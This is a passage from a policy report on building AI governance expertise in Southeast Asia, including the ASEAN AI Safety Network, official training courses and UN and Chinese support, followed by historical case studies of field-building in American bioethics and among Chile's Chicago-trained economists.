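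Sharing specialists saves the most when countries need them at different times. If 11 governments each needed someone to test AI models for 20 days a year, one person working 220 days could serve them all. But if all 11 became alarmed about a new model in the same month, that person could help only one of them that month.

### AI Safety Asia

AI Safety Asia (AISA), a non-profit founded in 2024, works mainly with officials and the experts who advise them. It began in Southeast Asia with six roundtables involving more than 30 people between September 2024 and March 2025. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), published jointly by AISA and Brookings, draws on those discussions to describe AI policy in 11 countries.

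The report found that every government in the region took AI seriously and that most wanted rules that leave room for business. The governments also shared the weaknesses of poor data, weak cybersecurity and too few skilled staff. Its ten recommendations favour compatible national approaches over a single regional law, and call for more cooperation on training, research and catastrophic risks.

The country profiles summarise the roundtable discussions and do not attempt a full survey of each country's policies, so the report is a useful introduction for outsiders but a weak basis for ranking governments. The meetings may have been more valuable than the report, because they could give officials contacts to consult in other governments. The contributors included Bunhong Taing, who directs policy and legal affairs at Cambodia's digital government committee, and Wan Sie Lee, who leads work on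 AI governance and safety at Singapore's media and telecoms regulator.

AISA has also considered what governments should do in an AI emergency. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, it co-hosted a session on three scenarios: a deepfake that damages relations between two countries before anyone can verify it, a cyberattack that spreads across borders, and an autonomous system that operates in one country, runs on computers in a second and harms a third. The panel included Lee, Stuart Russell and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

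This was a panel discussion, which is much less demanding than an exercise. In an exercise, officials have to make decisions by a deadline with incomplete information. The organisers can then measure how long each ministry took to find out who was in charge, and repeat the exercise a year later to see whether that time has fallen. AISA argued after the summit that regulators need enough trust to "pick up the phone" to each other, and an exercise could test whether they know whom to call.

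AI Safety Asia (2026) reports that it has engaged more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 Asian countries since 2024, an average of about 125 per country. That is a large number for such a young organisation, but "engaged" could mean that an official completed a course or attended a single webinar, and the figure does not show whether any of them worked differently afterwards.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Laos

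Singapore starts far ahead of its neighbours. It has an AI safety institute, a university institute for AI, and a regulator with a senior official responsible for AI safety. Like Kenya, it was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes. It also leads the working group on AI of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the 11-member regional bloc, so its officials are involved in most of the bloc's agreements on AI.

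Malaysia has less technical depth but can run a regional project. MyDIGITAL, an agency of its digital ministry, hosts a technology policy centre affiliated with the World Economic Forum. A researcher at an outside think tank, the Khazanah Research Institute, contributed to AISA's report. When Malaysia wanted ASEAN to create a body for AI safety, it had people who could carry out a feasibility study and consult the other governments.

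The only contributor Chua and colleagues list with a post in Laos is Alex Read, a technical specialist at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The list includes only people AISA managed to reach, so Lao officials who know the subject may be missing from it. Still, it is telling that the expert on Laos came from a foreign agency when Cambodia, Brunei and Timor-Leste had people of their own on the list.

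A single course therefore cannot suit all three countries. A Singaporean regulator would learn little from an introduction to risk categories and might gain more from comparing test results with British colleagues. In Laos, one well-trained official could enable a ministry to question a supplier's claims.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025 in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders agreed to create the ASEAN AI Safety Network. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) lists its tasks as building members' capacity, promoting safety research and helping countries adopt AI safely. It will support two existing groups, the senior officials responsible for digital policy and Singapore's working group. According to Gonzalez, in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*, Adrian Marcellus, who runs MyDIGITAL, hoped the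 network would give members a "better voice on the global stage".

Participation in the network is voluntary and nothing it produces will be binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. That made it easy for 11 very different governments to agree, but it also means that any of them can ignore the network without penalty.

The declaration left ministers to work out how the network would operate and how to fund it sustainably, and asked Malaysia to bring them a formal proposal. In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reports. Neither MyDIGITAL's announcement nor Free Malaysia Today's report of his statement, *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based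 in KL* (2026), gives a budget or a number of staff. Malaysia will presumably pay for the office, but the network also needs money to train officials and coordinate research in 11 countries.

The timetable has slipped too. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, expected the formal launch by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In July 2026, he told an audience in Shanghai that the network would be formally established "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). By then, 18 months after digital ministers first endorsed the project, it had a feasibility study, a declaration and a host city. If the launch has kept to the new schedule, the network is only now beginning its work.

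One likely reason for the delay is that ASEAN's chair changes every year and each chair brings its own priorities. Malaysia, the 2025 chair, made the network one of its economic priorities. The Philippines took over in 2026 and preferred to help small businesses use AI. Leaders adopted a declaration on that subject at their summit in Manila on 15 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. Singapore will chair next, and *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports plans, mostly aimed at wider use of AI, for shared AI tools and easier movement of data between countries.

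The rotating chair creates policy windows with known dates, as the EU presidency did for Spain. Someone could have taken a budget and staffing plan for the network to Malaysia before October 2025, and could still take one to the digital ministers' next meeting, in Brunei in January 2027. But each chair has only a year, and its successor has little reason to finish its projects.

AISA can claim little credit for the network's creation. Ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, four months after the first roundtable and seven months before AISA's report came out. The roundtables may have helped officials think about the idea, but Malaysia did the preparatory work and had a year as chair to promote it. ASEAN would very probably have adopted the same declaration without AISA. AISA could contribute more by helping the network do something useful, since the network will need trainers and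 a list of experts, and AISA already has both.

### Could Singapore's institute serve its neighbours?

Southeast Asian countries could start pooling expertise immediately for some purposes. Companies sell the same models across the region, and a model that can help a criminal write malware in Singapore can also do so in Vientiane. One test for that ability is enough, and if Singapore's agreements with developers allow it to share the results, every ministry in ASEAN could use them.

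Tests of how a model behaves in local languages are harder to share. In November 2026 a UN scientific panel found large gaps in performance in many underrepresented languages, and reported that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Singapore's official languages are English, Malay, Mandarin and Tamil, so its staff could help Malaysia and Brunei, and to some extent Indonesia, whose language is close to Malay. They could help much less with Lao, Khmer or Burmese.

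The panel's brief recommends evaluation sets (fixed collections of test questions and criteria for judging the answers) that native speakers help to write. Lao officials and teachers could sensibly write the questions and judge the answers, while Singapore supplied the computers and the method. Laos would get test results it could not have produced alone, and a few people there would learn testing by doing it.

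Cybersecurity is an encouraging precedent. Singapore trains its neighbours' specialists at a joint centre with ASEAN, and the bloc launched a regional computer emergency response team there in October 2024. By May 2025 every member had joined the team's system for sharing information, according to Japan's Digital Agency (2026). Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026) described the team as fully operational in January 2026, although ASEAN's leaders still welcomed "progress in operationalising" it that May. Even if it was not fully operational by then, the team has developed faster than the AI network.

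However, the cybersecurity team had an advantage that the AI network lacks. Countries have national cybersecurity response teams, so a warning from Singapore goes to people whose job is to act on it. A warning about an AI model would often reach an official who also handles broadband licences. Pooling expertise works best when each country has at least one person who can use it, so training officials and sharing experts belong in the same plan.

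Singapore's institute cannot do some of this work for other countries. It answers to Singapore's ministers, who will put their own country first in an emergency. Like the regional team proposed for Africa, it would also be little help with questions of local law.

The region has begun to share hardware too. ASEAN (2026) announced after its May summit that researchers in all member states could use its first shared supercomputer, which runs at 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 × 10^15 operations a second. At 35% of that speed, a training run of 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, would take more than 200 years. The true time may be several times shorter, because supercomputer ratings are often based on more precise, slower arithmetic than AI training needs. The machine is still too slow to train a frontier model, but it could run and test smaller ones, including the open models that a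 Lao or Cambodian ministry might adopt.

### Two days, four days, four months

Foreign organisations provide much of the training for officials, and most of it is short. In December 2025 the Dutch institute Clingendael ran a four-day online training for diplomats and officials from ASEAN countries. Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy* (2026) describes sessions on civil and military AI governance, disinformation, and the use of AI in diplomats' own work. Participants also worked in groups to identify the most pressing AI risks to their institutions, decide whether existing governance instruments would help, and propose practical measures.

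That assignment is the best feature of the course, because it made officials apply what they had heard to decisions they might face. It also gave the organisers written work they could have compared with what the participants did six months later. Clingendael reports lively exchanges and strong commitment, but doesn't give the number of participants or any later results.

A course in Cairo was half as long, at two days. UNDP and the GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, taught senior Egyptian officials and regulators, along with policymakers from Libya, Sudan, Tanzania and Jordan. iAfrica reports that the GSMA's experts introduced a "maturity roadmap", which institutions can use to assess how ready they are to adopt AI responsibly. The article appeared as the course began, so it could not have reported results.

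Kenya's CIPIT fellowship, which teaches regulators for four months, is a useful contrast:

| Training | Length | Participants | Outcome reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP and GSMA, Cairo | Two days | Senior officials from five countries | None, as the article appeared at the start |
| Clingendael, online | Four days | Officials and diplomats from ASEAN countries | Lively discussion |
| CIPIT, Nairobi | Four months | Six fellows in the first cohort | Fellows who finished |

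The longer course reached few people, and its organisers also reported only who finished. More time should allow an official to draft a clause, get criticism and revise it, which nobody can do properly in two days. But senior officials can rarely leave work for four months. A short course may be the only kind a deputy minister will attend, and it may be enough if the aim is to teach them when to call a specialist.

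The best evidence that attendance is a poor measure of learning comes from schools. The ASEAN Foundation's AI Ready ASEAN programme, funded by Google's charitable arm, had trained more than 100,000 people by February 2026. The foundation also studied how prepared students, teachers and parents were for AI in ten countries. In Vietnam, nearly two-thirds of teachers had completed an AI-related course, compared with about a quarter of students. Confidence was high, but assessments revealed gaps in basic understanding, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026).

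This goes further than counting certificates, because someone checked what participants knew. It suggests that the usual questionnaire, which asks participants whether they feel more confident, may measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show whether the courses worked.

Officials would be easier to assess than teachers because their work produces documents. An organiser with more applicants than places could choose among the suitable applicants by lottery. Three months after the course, all applicants would receive the same task, such as finding the problems in a supplier's contract for a system that screens benefit claims. Specialists would mark the answers without knowing who had attended. A year later, the organiser could look for changes in real contracts, which is the result that matters, although other people also influence those contracts.

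All this would cost little more than the course itself. Officials can also learn the method. *From an AI Revolution to Resolution* (Kumar, 2025) recommends an online course from a United Nations University institute that teaches officials in developing countries to evaluate digital policies. Its graduates could start by evaluating the training that foreigners offer them.

### Help from the United Nations and China

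The UN panel that studied language gaps has 40 members, whom the General Assembly approved in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, notes that the panel's mandate includes informing capacity-building efforts. In its November brief, released just before an AI safety summit in Barbados, the panel told governments that they do not need their own frontier model. They can use existing systems, adapt open models or build small ones for particular tasks, and such systems have already produced documented benefits in health and agriculture.

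This is good advice for a country with little money, and so is the panel's view of where to spend it. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that data and the rules for managing it are the most reusable investment but attract the least money. A well-made collection of Lao medical texts, for instance, would stay useful each time a better model came out.

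The panel was less convincing when it suggested that countries could avoid many of AI's risks this way. A ministry that uses only a small crop-disease model avoids the risks of relying on a large one, but the country's citizens can still lose their savings to a criminal who uses a frontier model from abroad. Southeast Asia is already a centre of online fraud. Governments there therefore need people who understand frontier models, even if they decide not to buy them.

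Writing in July about the panel's earlier report, McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable and relies on private companies to pay for it and supply the expertise. Capacity-building of this kind could leave poorer countries more dependent on the same few firms. The November brief partly addresses this problem by recommending open models and locally collected data, but a country that adapts an open model on rented computers still depends on whoever made the model and owns the computers.

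China offers an alternative source of support through the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation is supposed to help developing countries build capacity, set standards and adopt AI, but it is too new to have a record. The clearest account of what it might do comes from Sam Daws, an adviser to an AI governance programme at Oxford, in an interview with the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Daws thinks the organisation could work with UN agencies, and that Chinese universities, think tanks and diplomats could train diplomats from developing countries' smaller missions to the UN.

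Recipients could gain a lot from this. China promotes open models that are cheap to run and local engineers can adapt, and a mission with three diplomats may have nobody else offering to explain a draft resolution on AI. Daws also sets the sensible conditions that training should follow priorities the recipient chooses, suit local languages and fit with other donors' work.

Whoever trains officials may also shape their views, as Chile's experience with economists trained abroad suggests. Trainers can do this by choosing the examples, supplying the vocabulary, leaving out awkward subjects and becoming the people officials call afterwards, without ever telling them what to think. A Chinese course might present AI governance mainly as a matter of national sovereignty and barely cover state surveillance. An official who had taken only that course might never raise surveillance in a negotiation,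 and nobody could identify when China had exerted influence.

Western governments and companies have the same opportunity. An official who fills in the GSMA's roadmap will think about how to adopt AI responsibly and perhaps less about whether to adopt it. ASEAN (2026) credits four people from Google as contributors to its latest *Digital Outlook*, which has a chapter on the digital regulations of countries where Google does business. The Google contributors may have improved the report, and naming them lets readers judge. But a ministry without its own researchers to check such a chapter may simply use it.

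None of this is evidence that training has changed any Southeast Asian government's position. To find out, a researcher could ask officials which risks they consider serious before and after a course, then compare those who took a Chinese course with those who took a Dutch one. Votes and signatures are weaker evidence, because a government that already agrees with China is more likely to send its officials to Shanghai.

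Southeast Asian countries have a choice of teachers. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States presented plans for digital cooperation with ASEAN for 2026, according to Crowell & Moring. In November, Malaysia asked for closer work with China on AI safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026), and South Korea's president proposed an AI initiative for the region (The Korea Times, *Lee pledges to expand AI, cultural cooperation with ASEAN*, 2026). Officials who hear from several rivals are more likely to notice what each leaves out. Singapore and Malaysia can spare people to attend several programs, but if a ministry in Laos has two officials who understand AI and accepts every invitation, both will often be away.

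## American bioethics: a field that was ready when commissions and courts needed it

American bioethics, the study of moral questions raised by medicine and biology, has had half a century to produce results, whereas an official who took a course on AI policy in 2025 has had about a year to use it. Foundations and other funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and within about fifteen years bioethicists had largely replaced doctors as the country's recognised authorities on medical ethics.

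### A funder looks for precedents

That estimate comes from Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, which has since paid for several of the AI programmes in Africa and Europe. Muehlhauser found candidates in lists of well-known philanthropic projects, colleagues' suggestions and his own reading. He chose cases mainly because they resembled the field of AI risk as it looked in mid-2016 and because good histories of them were available. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other seven fields much faster, and he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement.

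Muehlhauser's first main finding is that most of the obvious methods have been tried and often work. For an academic field, these are workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. For a campaign, they are student clubs, local meetings and popular media. The John A. Hartford Foundation, for example, had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012 to build American geriatrics. It paid for training, research and new centres, and worked with its grantees to get questions about older patients into licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Some grants disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation's money.

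The second finding is that deliberate effort explains much more of the growth of some fields than of others. American environmentalists' most useful legal tool is probably a 1969 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects. The large environmental organisations had almost no part in writing or passing it. A senator proposed it, the clause on impact statements was vague and nearly dropped out of the bill, and judges happened to interpret that clause broadly.

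The choice of cases limits the first finding in particular. Historians write about fields that grew, or at least attracted attention, and seldom about one that received five years of grants and disappeared. Only two of the eight fields Muehlhauser describes grew slowly. His study is good evidence that fellowships and research centres can build a field, but it doesn't show how often they fail.

### New machines and an old monopoly

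For most of the twentieth century, Americans left medical ethics to doctors, but new treatments made this harder. In Seattle in the early 1960s, Belding Scribner found a way to connect patients to a dialysis machine repeatedly, which could keep people with failed kidneys alive indefinitely. His centre had 17 places and far more candidates. According to *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016), Scribner saw that medicine could not settle who should get a place, so he appointed a committee of a surgeon and members of the public, including a minister, a banker and a housewife. They considered candidates' income, marital status and "future potential". After newspapers reported this, critics called the group the God Committee.

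In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher exposed abuses in medical experiments, and the following year Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in South Africa. Muehlhauser also lists the Tuskegee study among the scandals that gave rise to bioethics from the 1960s on. In that study, the US Public Health Service deceived African American men with syphilis and left them untreated for decades. The public learned of the study only in 1972, after the two main bioethics centres had opened, so it helps to explain why Congress acted but not why the centres were founded.

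Senator Walter Mondale held hearings in 1968 on a proposal for a national commission on the ethics of medical research. Most of the doctors and scientists who testified thought the problems were exaggerated, and some were openly hostile. Barnard told Mondale that he was "seeing ghosts where there are no ghosts" and that a commission of outsiders would insult American doctors. Barnard's teacher, Owen Wangensteen, could not see how theologians, lawyers or philosophers would help. Mondale kept reintroducing the proposal, and it passed in 1973.

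### Two centres and a textbook

The year after the hearings, the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the Hastings Center near New York. Early funders included John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. The founders had expected at most five staff and an annual budget below $500,000, but by the end of the 1970s the center had 15 staff and a budget of nearly $1 million. It published what became the field's leading journal, and its summer workshops gave many people their first systematic introduction to bioethics.

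The Kennedy Foundation created the second centre, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University, in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students, and it later built a research library and edited an encyclopedia. The foundation also paid for teaching programmes at Harvard and the University of Wisconsin.

These careers were still insecure. A former Hastings researcher recalls in Bioethics Today's *A Tribute to Daniel Callahan 1930-2019* that Callahan periodically warned staff that money might run out within months, and that they discussed over coffee what they would do if the centre closed. Few other places employed bioethicists at the time.

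Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, sociologists who wrote a history of bioethics, think the field would very probably have been "stillborn" without foundation and federal money. Muehlhauser thinks it would have grown much more slowly without philanthropists, but he finds this hard to establish, partly because public agencies also funded it.

### The commission needed staff

Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in 1974. By law, no more than five of the commission's 11 members could be scientists or doctors, according to Chadwick and Wilson (2018), in *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*. The others came from law, philosophy, theology, the social sciences and the general public. *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* attributes this composition partly to doctors' refusal to accept outside scrutiny, which had frustrated politicians.

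The commission's best-known product is the Belmont Report of 1978, which based the rules for research on people on three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Kennedy Institute, was its main author. He joined the commission's staff in December 1976, and writing the report was his only major assignment. By then he had been working for over a year with a colleague, James Childress, on a textbook that used similar principles. Beauchamp says that he wrote the two at the same time and that each influenced the other, though many commentators later assumed that the textbook grew out of the report.

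In 1974, the field therefore had a person with a salary, an office, a research assistant and a half-developed theory, rather than a finished proposal. That person could turn the theory into a government document once the commission asked. This supports funding jobs more than funding a large stock of proposals, at least when nobody yet knows which questions the government will ask.

Bioethics is also not a clear example of early entry, because Hastings opened five years before the commission but one year after Mondale's hearings. Its founders already knew that at least one senator was interested, and Mondale became one of the centre's first fellows. About six years passed between the hearings and the commission, so a group that started when politicians first showed interest still had time to prepare, whereas Kenyan senators gave the public only a few weeks.

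### What the surveys counted

Medical schools changed almost as much as government did. In 1972 researchers surveyed 102 American medical schools. Of the 94 that replied, none required a course in medical ethics, and 15 taught no medical ethics at all. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years.

The historian and philosopher Robert Baker, whose *Before Bioethics* (2013) Muehlhauser quotes at length, explains why the new courses taught the bioethicists' approach. Publishers had no market for a textbook on the subject until schools began to require it. Instructors then needed a book, and Beauchamp and Childress had just written one. Students learned to reason from its four principles (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice) instead of from the doctors' own code. The textbook may have affected more doctors than any commission did.

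The spread of hospital ethics committees is the other common measure of success, though a less reliable one. Baker reports that 4.3% of hospitals with over 200 beds had a committee in a 1983 survey, and that 60% of hospitals had one by 1985. Aulisio puts the starting figure, for all hospitals, at about 1%. But the 60% comes from a different series of surveys, which Heitman (1995) describes in *Institutional Ethics Committees*, and in that series the share was already 26% in 1983.

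Even 60% may be too high, because the surveys counted only hospitals that replied, and those with a committee may have been more likely to reply. Two years after Maryland passed a law in 1987 requiring committees, 55 of 63 hospitals surveyed there had one, as did 14 of 18 in the District of Columbia. Only 29 of 114 had one in neighbouring Virginia. Growth was fast, but a rise from 4% to 60% in two years exaggerates it.

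Bioethicists also deserve only part of the credit. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on the case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state whose parents wanted doctors to remove her respirator. The court found for the family and recommended that guardians consult an ethics committee before making such decisions. It had taken the idea from an article by a physician, Karen Teel, and wrongly assumed that most hospitals already had such committees. The Hastings Center held a conference on ethics committees the following year.

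The strongest push for hospital ethics committees came in 1983, when the Reagan administration issued rules that treated withholding care from severely impaired newborns as discrimination. Medical and hospital associations sued, arguing that review by a local committee would be better than federal oversight. In 1984 the American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association both called for voluntary committees. Many hospitals probably set one up to keep federal investigators away. They could use a model bill that a later presidential commission had published in 1983, so bioethics supplied a design but didn't create the demand. The evidence that the field was ready when the government needed it is much better for the commissions than for the courts.

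### Baker's vacuum

Baker asks why only American doctors lost control of medical ethics, when Europe also had dialysis, transplants and its own scandals. He traces this to 1903, when the AMA revised its code after members rebelled against leaders who had used it to persecute rivals. From then until the 1970s, the AMA offered its principles as standards by which each physician could judge his own conduct, and avoided authoritative statements about what doctors should do. Organised medicine therefore had no answers when judges and legislators needed them. Baker compares this with Prohibition, when the ban on alcohol created a gap in the market that cola companies filled.

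Baker argues that medical societies in Europe had never stopped making such statements. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the terms of euthanasia with the legal authorities and did not involve bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service rationed dialysis by quietly denying it to older patients, without the kind of public argument that took place in Seattle.

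The word "vacuum" doesn't quite fit the 1968 hearings. Barnard and Wangensteen claimed medical ethics as the exclusive province of doctors, an authority the profession went on to lose. Doctors had no answer to the questions politicians were asking, and they refused to help anyone else find one.

The European comparison also has a weakness, because the courts differed as well as the doctors' organisations. British judges ruled in 1957 that a doctor who followed standard medical practice was not negligent, and for decades they left most questions of conduct to the profession. American judges were more willing to intervene, which gave people outside medicine more opportunities to be useful.

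Britain's later history also fits Baker's explanation poorly. In 1967 the physician Maurice Pappworth exposed dangerous experiments on British patients and called for a law requiring committees with at least one outside member. The Labour government left the matter to the profession. In 1980 the lawyer Ian Kennedy made similar demands in a series of BBC lectures, and this time senior doctors took them seriously. In 1982 the government chose a philosopher, Mary Warnock, to lead an inquiry into embryo research, with doctors and scientists in the minority. Chadwick and Wilson attribute the difference to the Conservative victory of 1979, which brought in ministers who distrusted self-regulating professions. The government chose to take some authority away from British doctors, who had not left a vacuum.

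Chadwick and Wilson also recount that Singapore's government promoted bioethics in the 1990s to assure foreign biomedical companies that the country had strict standards. So a new field can gain influence by filling a vacuum, or because a government wants independent advice for its own reasons.

Baker's emphasis shifted in his later book, *Making Modern Medical Ethics*, which traces bioethics to dissenters and whistleblowers who challenged the medical establishment. If they created the demand for bioethics, the centres contributed less to the field's success than the vacuum story implies.

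### Useful to whom?

Doctors tolerated the outsiders' answers because they worked, at least in the short run, according to Baker's view as summarised in Mohr's review of *Before Bioethics*. Surgeons could use the concept of brain death to decide when to remove organs, and informed consent defined what researchers had to obtain from a patient. Doctors gained legal protection and could carry on with their work, and the public trusted advisers who had no obvious stake in the outcome.

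*What Can History Do for Bioethics?* (Wilson, 2011) describes the historian Tina Stevens's argument that bioethics gained influence because it made medical research look legitimate and avoided deeper questions about doctors' power. Bioethicists have rejected this account as unfair. But if Stevens is even partly right, a field can become influential by telling powerful people what they find acceptable, so its influence is weak evidence that it did any good.

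Callahan came to have a similar regret. He had wanted bioethicists to ask what new biology would do to society, but money and interest were easier to find for clinical problems such as better consent forms, as Schütz (2023) describes in *Strategic Ambiguity*. A second Hastings journal, meant for longer and more reflective work, closed after two volumes. AI governance researchers who depend on ministries for work could face the same pressure, since a ministry is more likely to want a procurement checklist than a paper on whether it should buy an AI system.

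### When early entry pays

The American case suggests that before starting a new centre, a funder should find out whom the government would otherwise ask for advice. If a respected regulator or law faculty already gives officials usable answers, a new centre will probably have little influence, as was true of aspiring bioethicists in Europe for years. Where officials turn to established figures, as South Africa's minister did for his expert panel, it may be better to pay for a post inside an established institution than to start a competing one.

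A new group should have more influence where officials have no other source of advice. Early American bioethicists had this advantage because the AMA had stayed silent for decades. But even where local AI researchers are scarce, AI companies, consultants and foreign governments readily tell ministries what to do. Officials in a small country may have plenty of advice and still lack an adviser with no commercial or diplomatic interest in it. Early bioethicists also benefited from seeming disinterested, and a local AI group could too, provided its funding does not make it look like another foreign adviser.

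Bioethics also had an advantage that few of these countries can copy, because the United States had more than a hundred medical schools and some of the world's richest foundations. Callahan recalls that after the 1980s, none of the big national foundations that had supported Hastings regularly made bioethics grants. The field survived because medical schools and hospitals needed people to teach courses and advise committees, which gave bioethicists jobs that did not depend on philanthropy. A country with three universities could require every law student to take a course on AI and still create only a few posts.

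### Publicity before expertise

Bioethics prospered despite offending doctors, while cryonics and molecular nanotechnology offended scientists in neighbouring fields and did not prosper. Cryonicists preserve people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler popularised in a 1986 book, is a proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines.

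Muehlhauser found that early advocates of both fields sought a wide popular audience before doing much technical work. They attracted a lot of press coverage, which annoyed the cryobiologists and chemists whose support they would later need. Many of these scientists thought speculation was getting more attention than real research, and some wrongly believed it was also getting a lot of money. Advocates made matters worse by being dismissive of the established fields.

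According to one cryonicist's history, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed a professional society's bylaws to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only company selling suitable storage vessels. The author was a party to the dispute and may be biased. Drexler's exclusion is better documented. In December 2003 a journal published letters in which the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told him that molecular assembly was impossible. Two days later President Bush signed a law that provided $3.7 billion for nanotechnology but set aside none of it for Drexler's idea.

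The simplest explanation is that scientists rejected both fields because they doubted the central claims. Muehlhauser accepts that this may be the whole explanation, and he is very unsure whether publicity and rudeness made any difference. Both cases involved doubtful science, so nobody can separate its effect from any effect of publicity and rudeness.

If antagonism did matter, it was probably because of who controlled the money and the jobs. Chemists advised the government on nanotechnology grants, so Drexler needed their approval. Bioethicists got their money from foundations and their authority from Congress, and needed doctors' cooperation only later, when they had something useful to offer. AI governance researchers in a small country are in a position more like Drexler's. A campaigner might dismiss local computer scientists as naive about extreme risks, but a minister will often ask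 those same scientists whether the campaigner is credible. The professors who warned Brazilian students away from AI safety in 2023 had that kind of influence.

### Funders who changed their minds

The American conservative legal movement, which set out in the 1970s to counter liberal influence on the courts, is a useful example mainly because its funders noticed that their first attempt was failing. They had paid for regional law firms that depended on local businesses. These businesses tended to abandon their free-market principles whenever a government rule favoured them, and the firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits instead of pursuing their own aims.

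In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh report for the Scaife Foundation, one of the funders. He recommended organising by issue instead of region, working near Washington, depending less on business and competing for students in universities. Several foundations moved their money accordingly, to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and to a second generation of law firms that won important Supreme Court cases. Muehlhauser takes this account from a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, which he rates very highly.

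Some of the early firms adapted on their own. Decker's *Political Investment, the Grassroots, and Policy Change* describes how the Pacific Legal Foundation opened in 1973 to defend California's government against liberal lawsuits. Within a year it was suing government agencies on behalf of property owners. Ronald Reagan's administration later hired several lawyers from this and similar groups. The funders had not planned this, but their money had kept trained people employed until a sympathetic government took office.

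The movement also trained people already in power. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended an economics seminar organised by the law professor Henry Manne. Attendance does not show that a judge changed any ruling. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a leading liberal on the Supreme Court, also attended.

A country without wealthy donors cannot copy most of this, but it could afford a report like Horowitz's. Funders would probably learn more from such a report than from organisers' accounts of their own programmes.

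## Chile: economists trained abroad before a change of regime

The US government paid to build the discipline of economics in Chile, whereas American foundations built bioethics and the conservative legal movement in the United States. From 1956, US funding helped young Chileans study economics at the University of Chicago, and some of them came back to teach at the Catholic University of Chile, known as the Católica. Governments took little notice of them until after the military coup of 1973. By 1975 these economists, the "Chicago Boys", were shaping the policies of General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship.

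### Scholarships with jobs attached

Chile had plenty of economists. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America was based in Santiago and promoted theories that favoured state planning and protection for local industry. The University of Chile had the country's most important economics school. The US ambassador, Willard Beaulac, considered it "a communist nest", according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago website. Manuel Gárate's *La revolución capitalista de Chile, 1973-2003* traces free-market ideas in Chile back to 1810, but few Chilean economists supported them in the 1950s. Gárate thinks the US government wanted to counter what it saw as socialist teaching.

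Albion Patterson, a US aid official, opened talks in 1953 with Theodore Schultz, who led economics at Chicago. Inkstick's *Chile's Chicago Boys* mentions $875,000 in US government grants to Schultz, though it is unclear how much was for Chile. The first students left for Chicago in September 1956. Nearly a hundred from the Católica went, mostly for master's degrees, and only six Chileans earned a Chicago doctorate in economics before 1973, according to Montes's *Friedman's two visits to Chile in context*. If the whole $875,000 paid for these students, the cost was about $9,000 each in the money of the time.

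The agreement also looked beyond the training, aiming to give the Católica at least four rigorously trained full-time professors, according to *Prólogo* (de Castro, 1992). Sergio de Castro was one of the Chicago graduates, and later became dean of the Católica's economics faculty and Pinochet's finance minister. He doesn't say how many students returned, but he dates a profound change in the Católica's teaching to October 1958, two years after the first group left. The fellowships in Nairobi and Cape Town, by contrast, ended without a post for the fellows.

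These jobs also outlasted the foreign money. According to *How Chile Was Saved* (Pinera, 2003), the agreement ran for three years and the universities renewed it twice, for a total of nine years. It would therefore have ended around 1965, eight years before the coup. A funder who judged the programme then would have seen a much better economics department and almost no effect on policy.

Training abroad was not unusual. Quesada describes another exchange, between the University of Chile and the University of California, with links to the Ford Foundation. So a foreign degree alone cannot explain why the Católica's economists went on to run the economy.

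### The campaign of 1970

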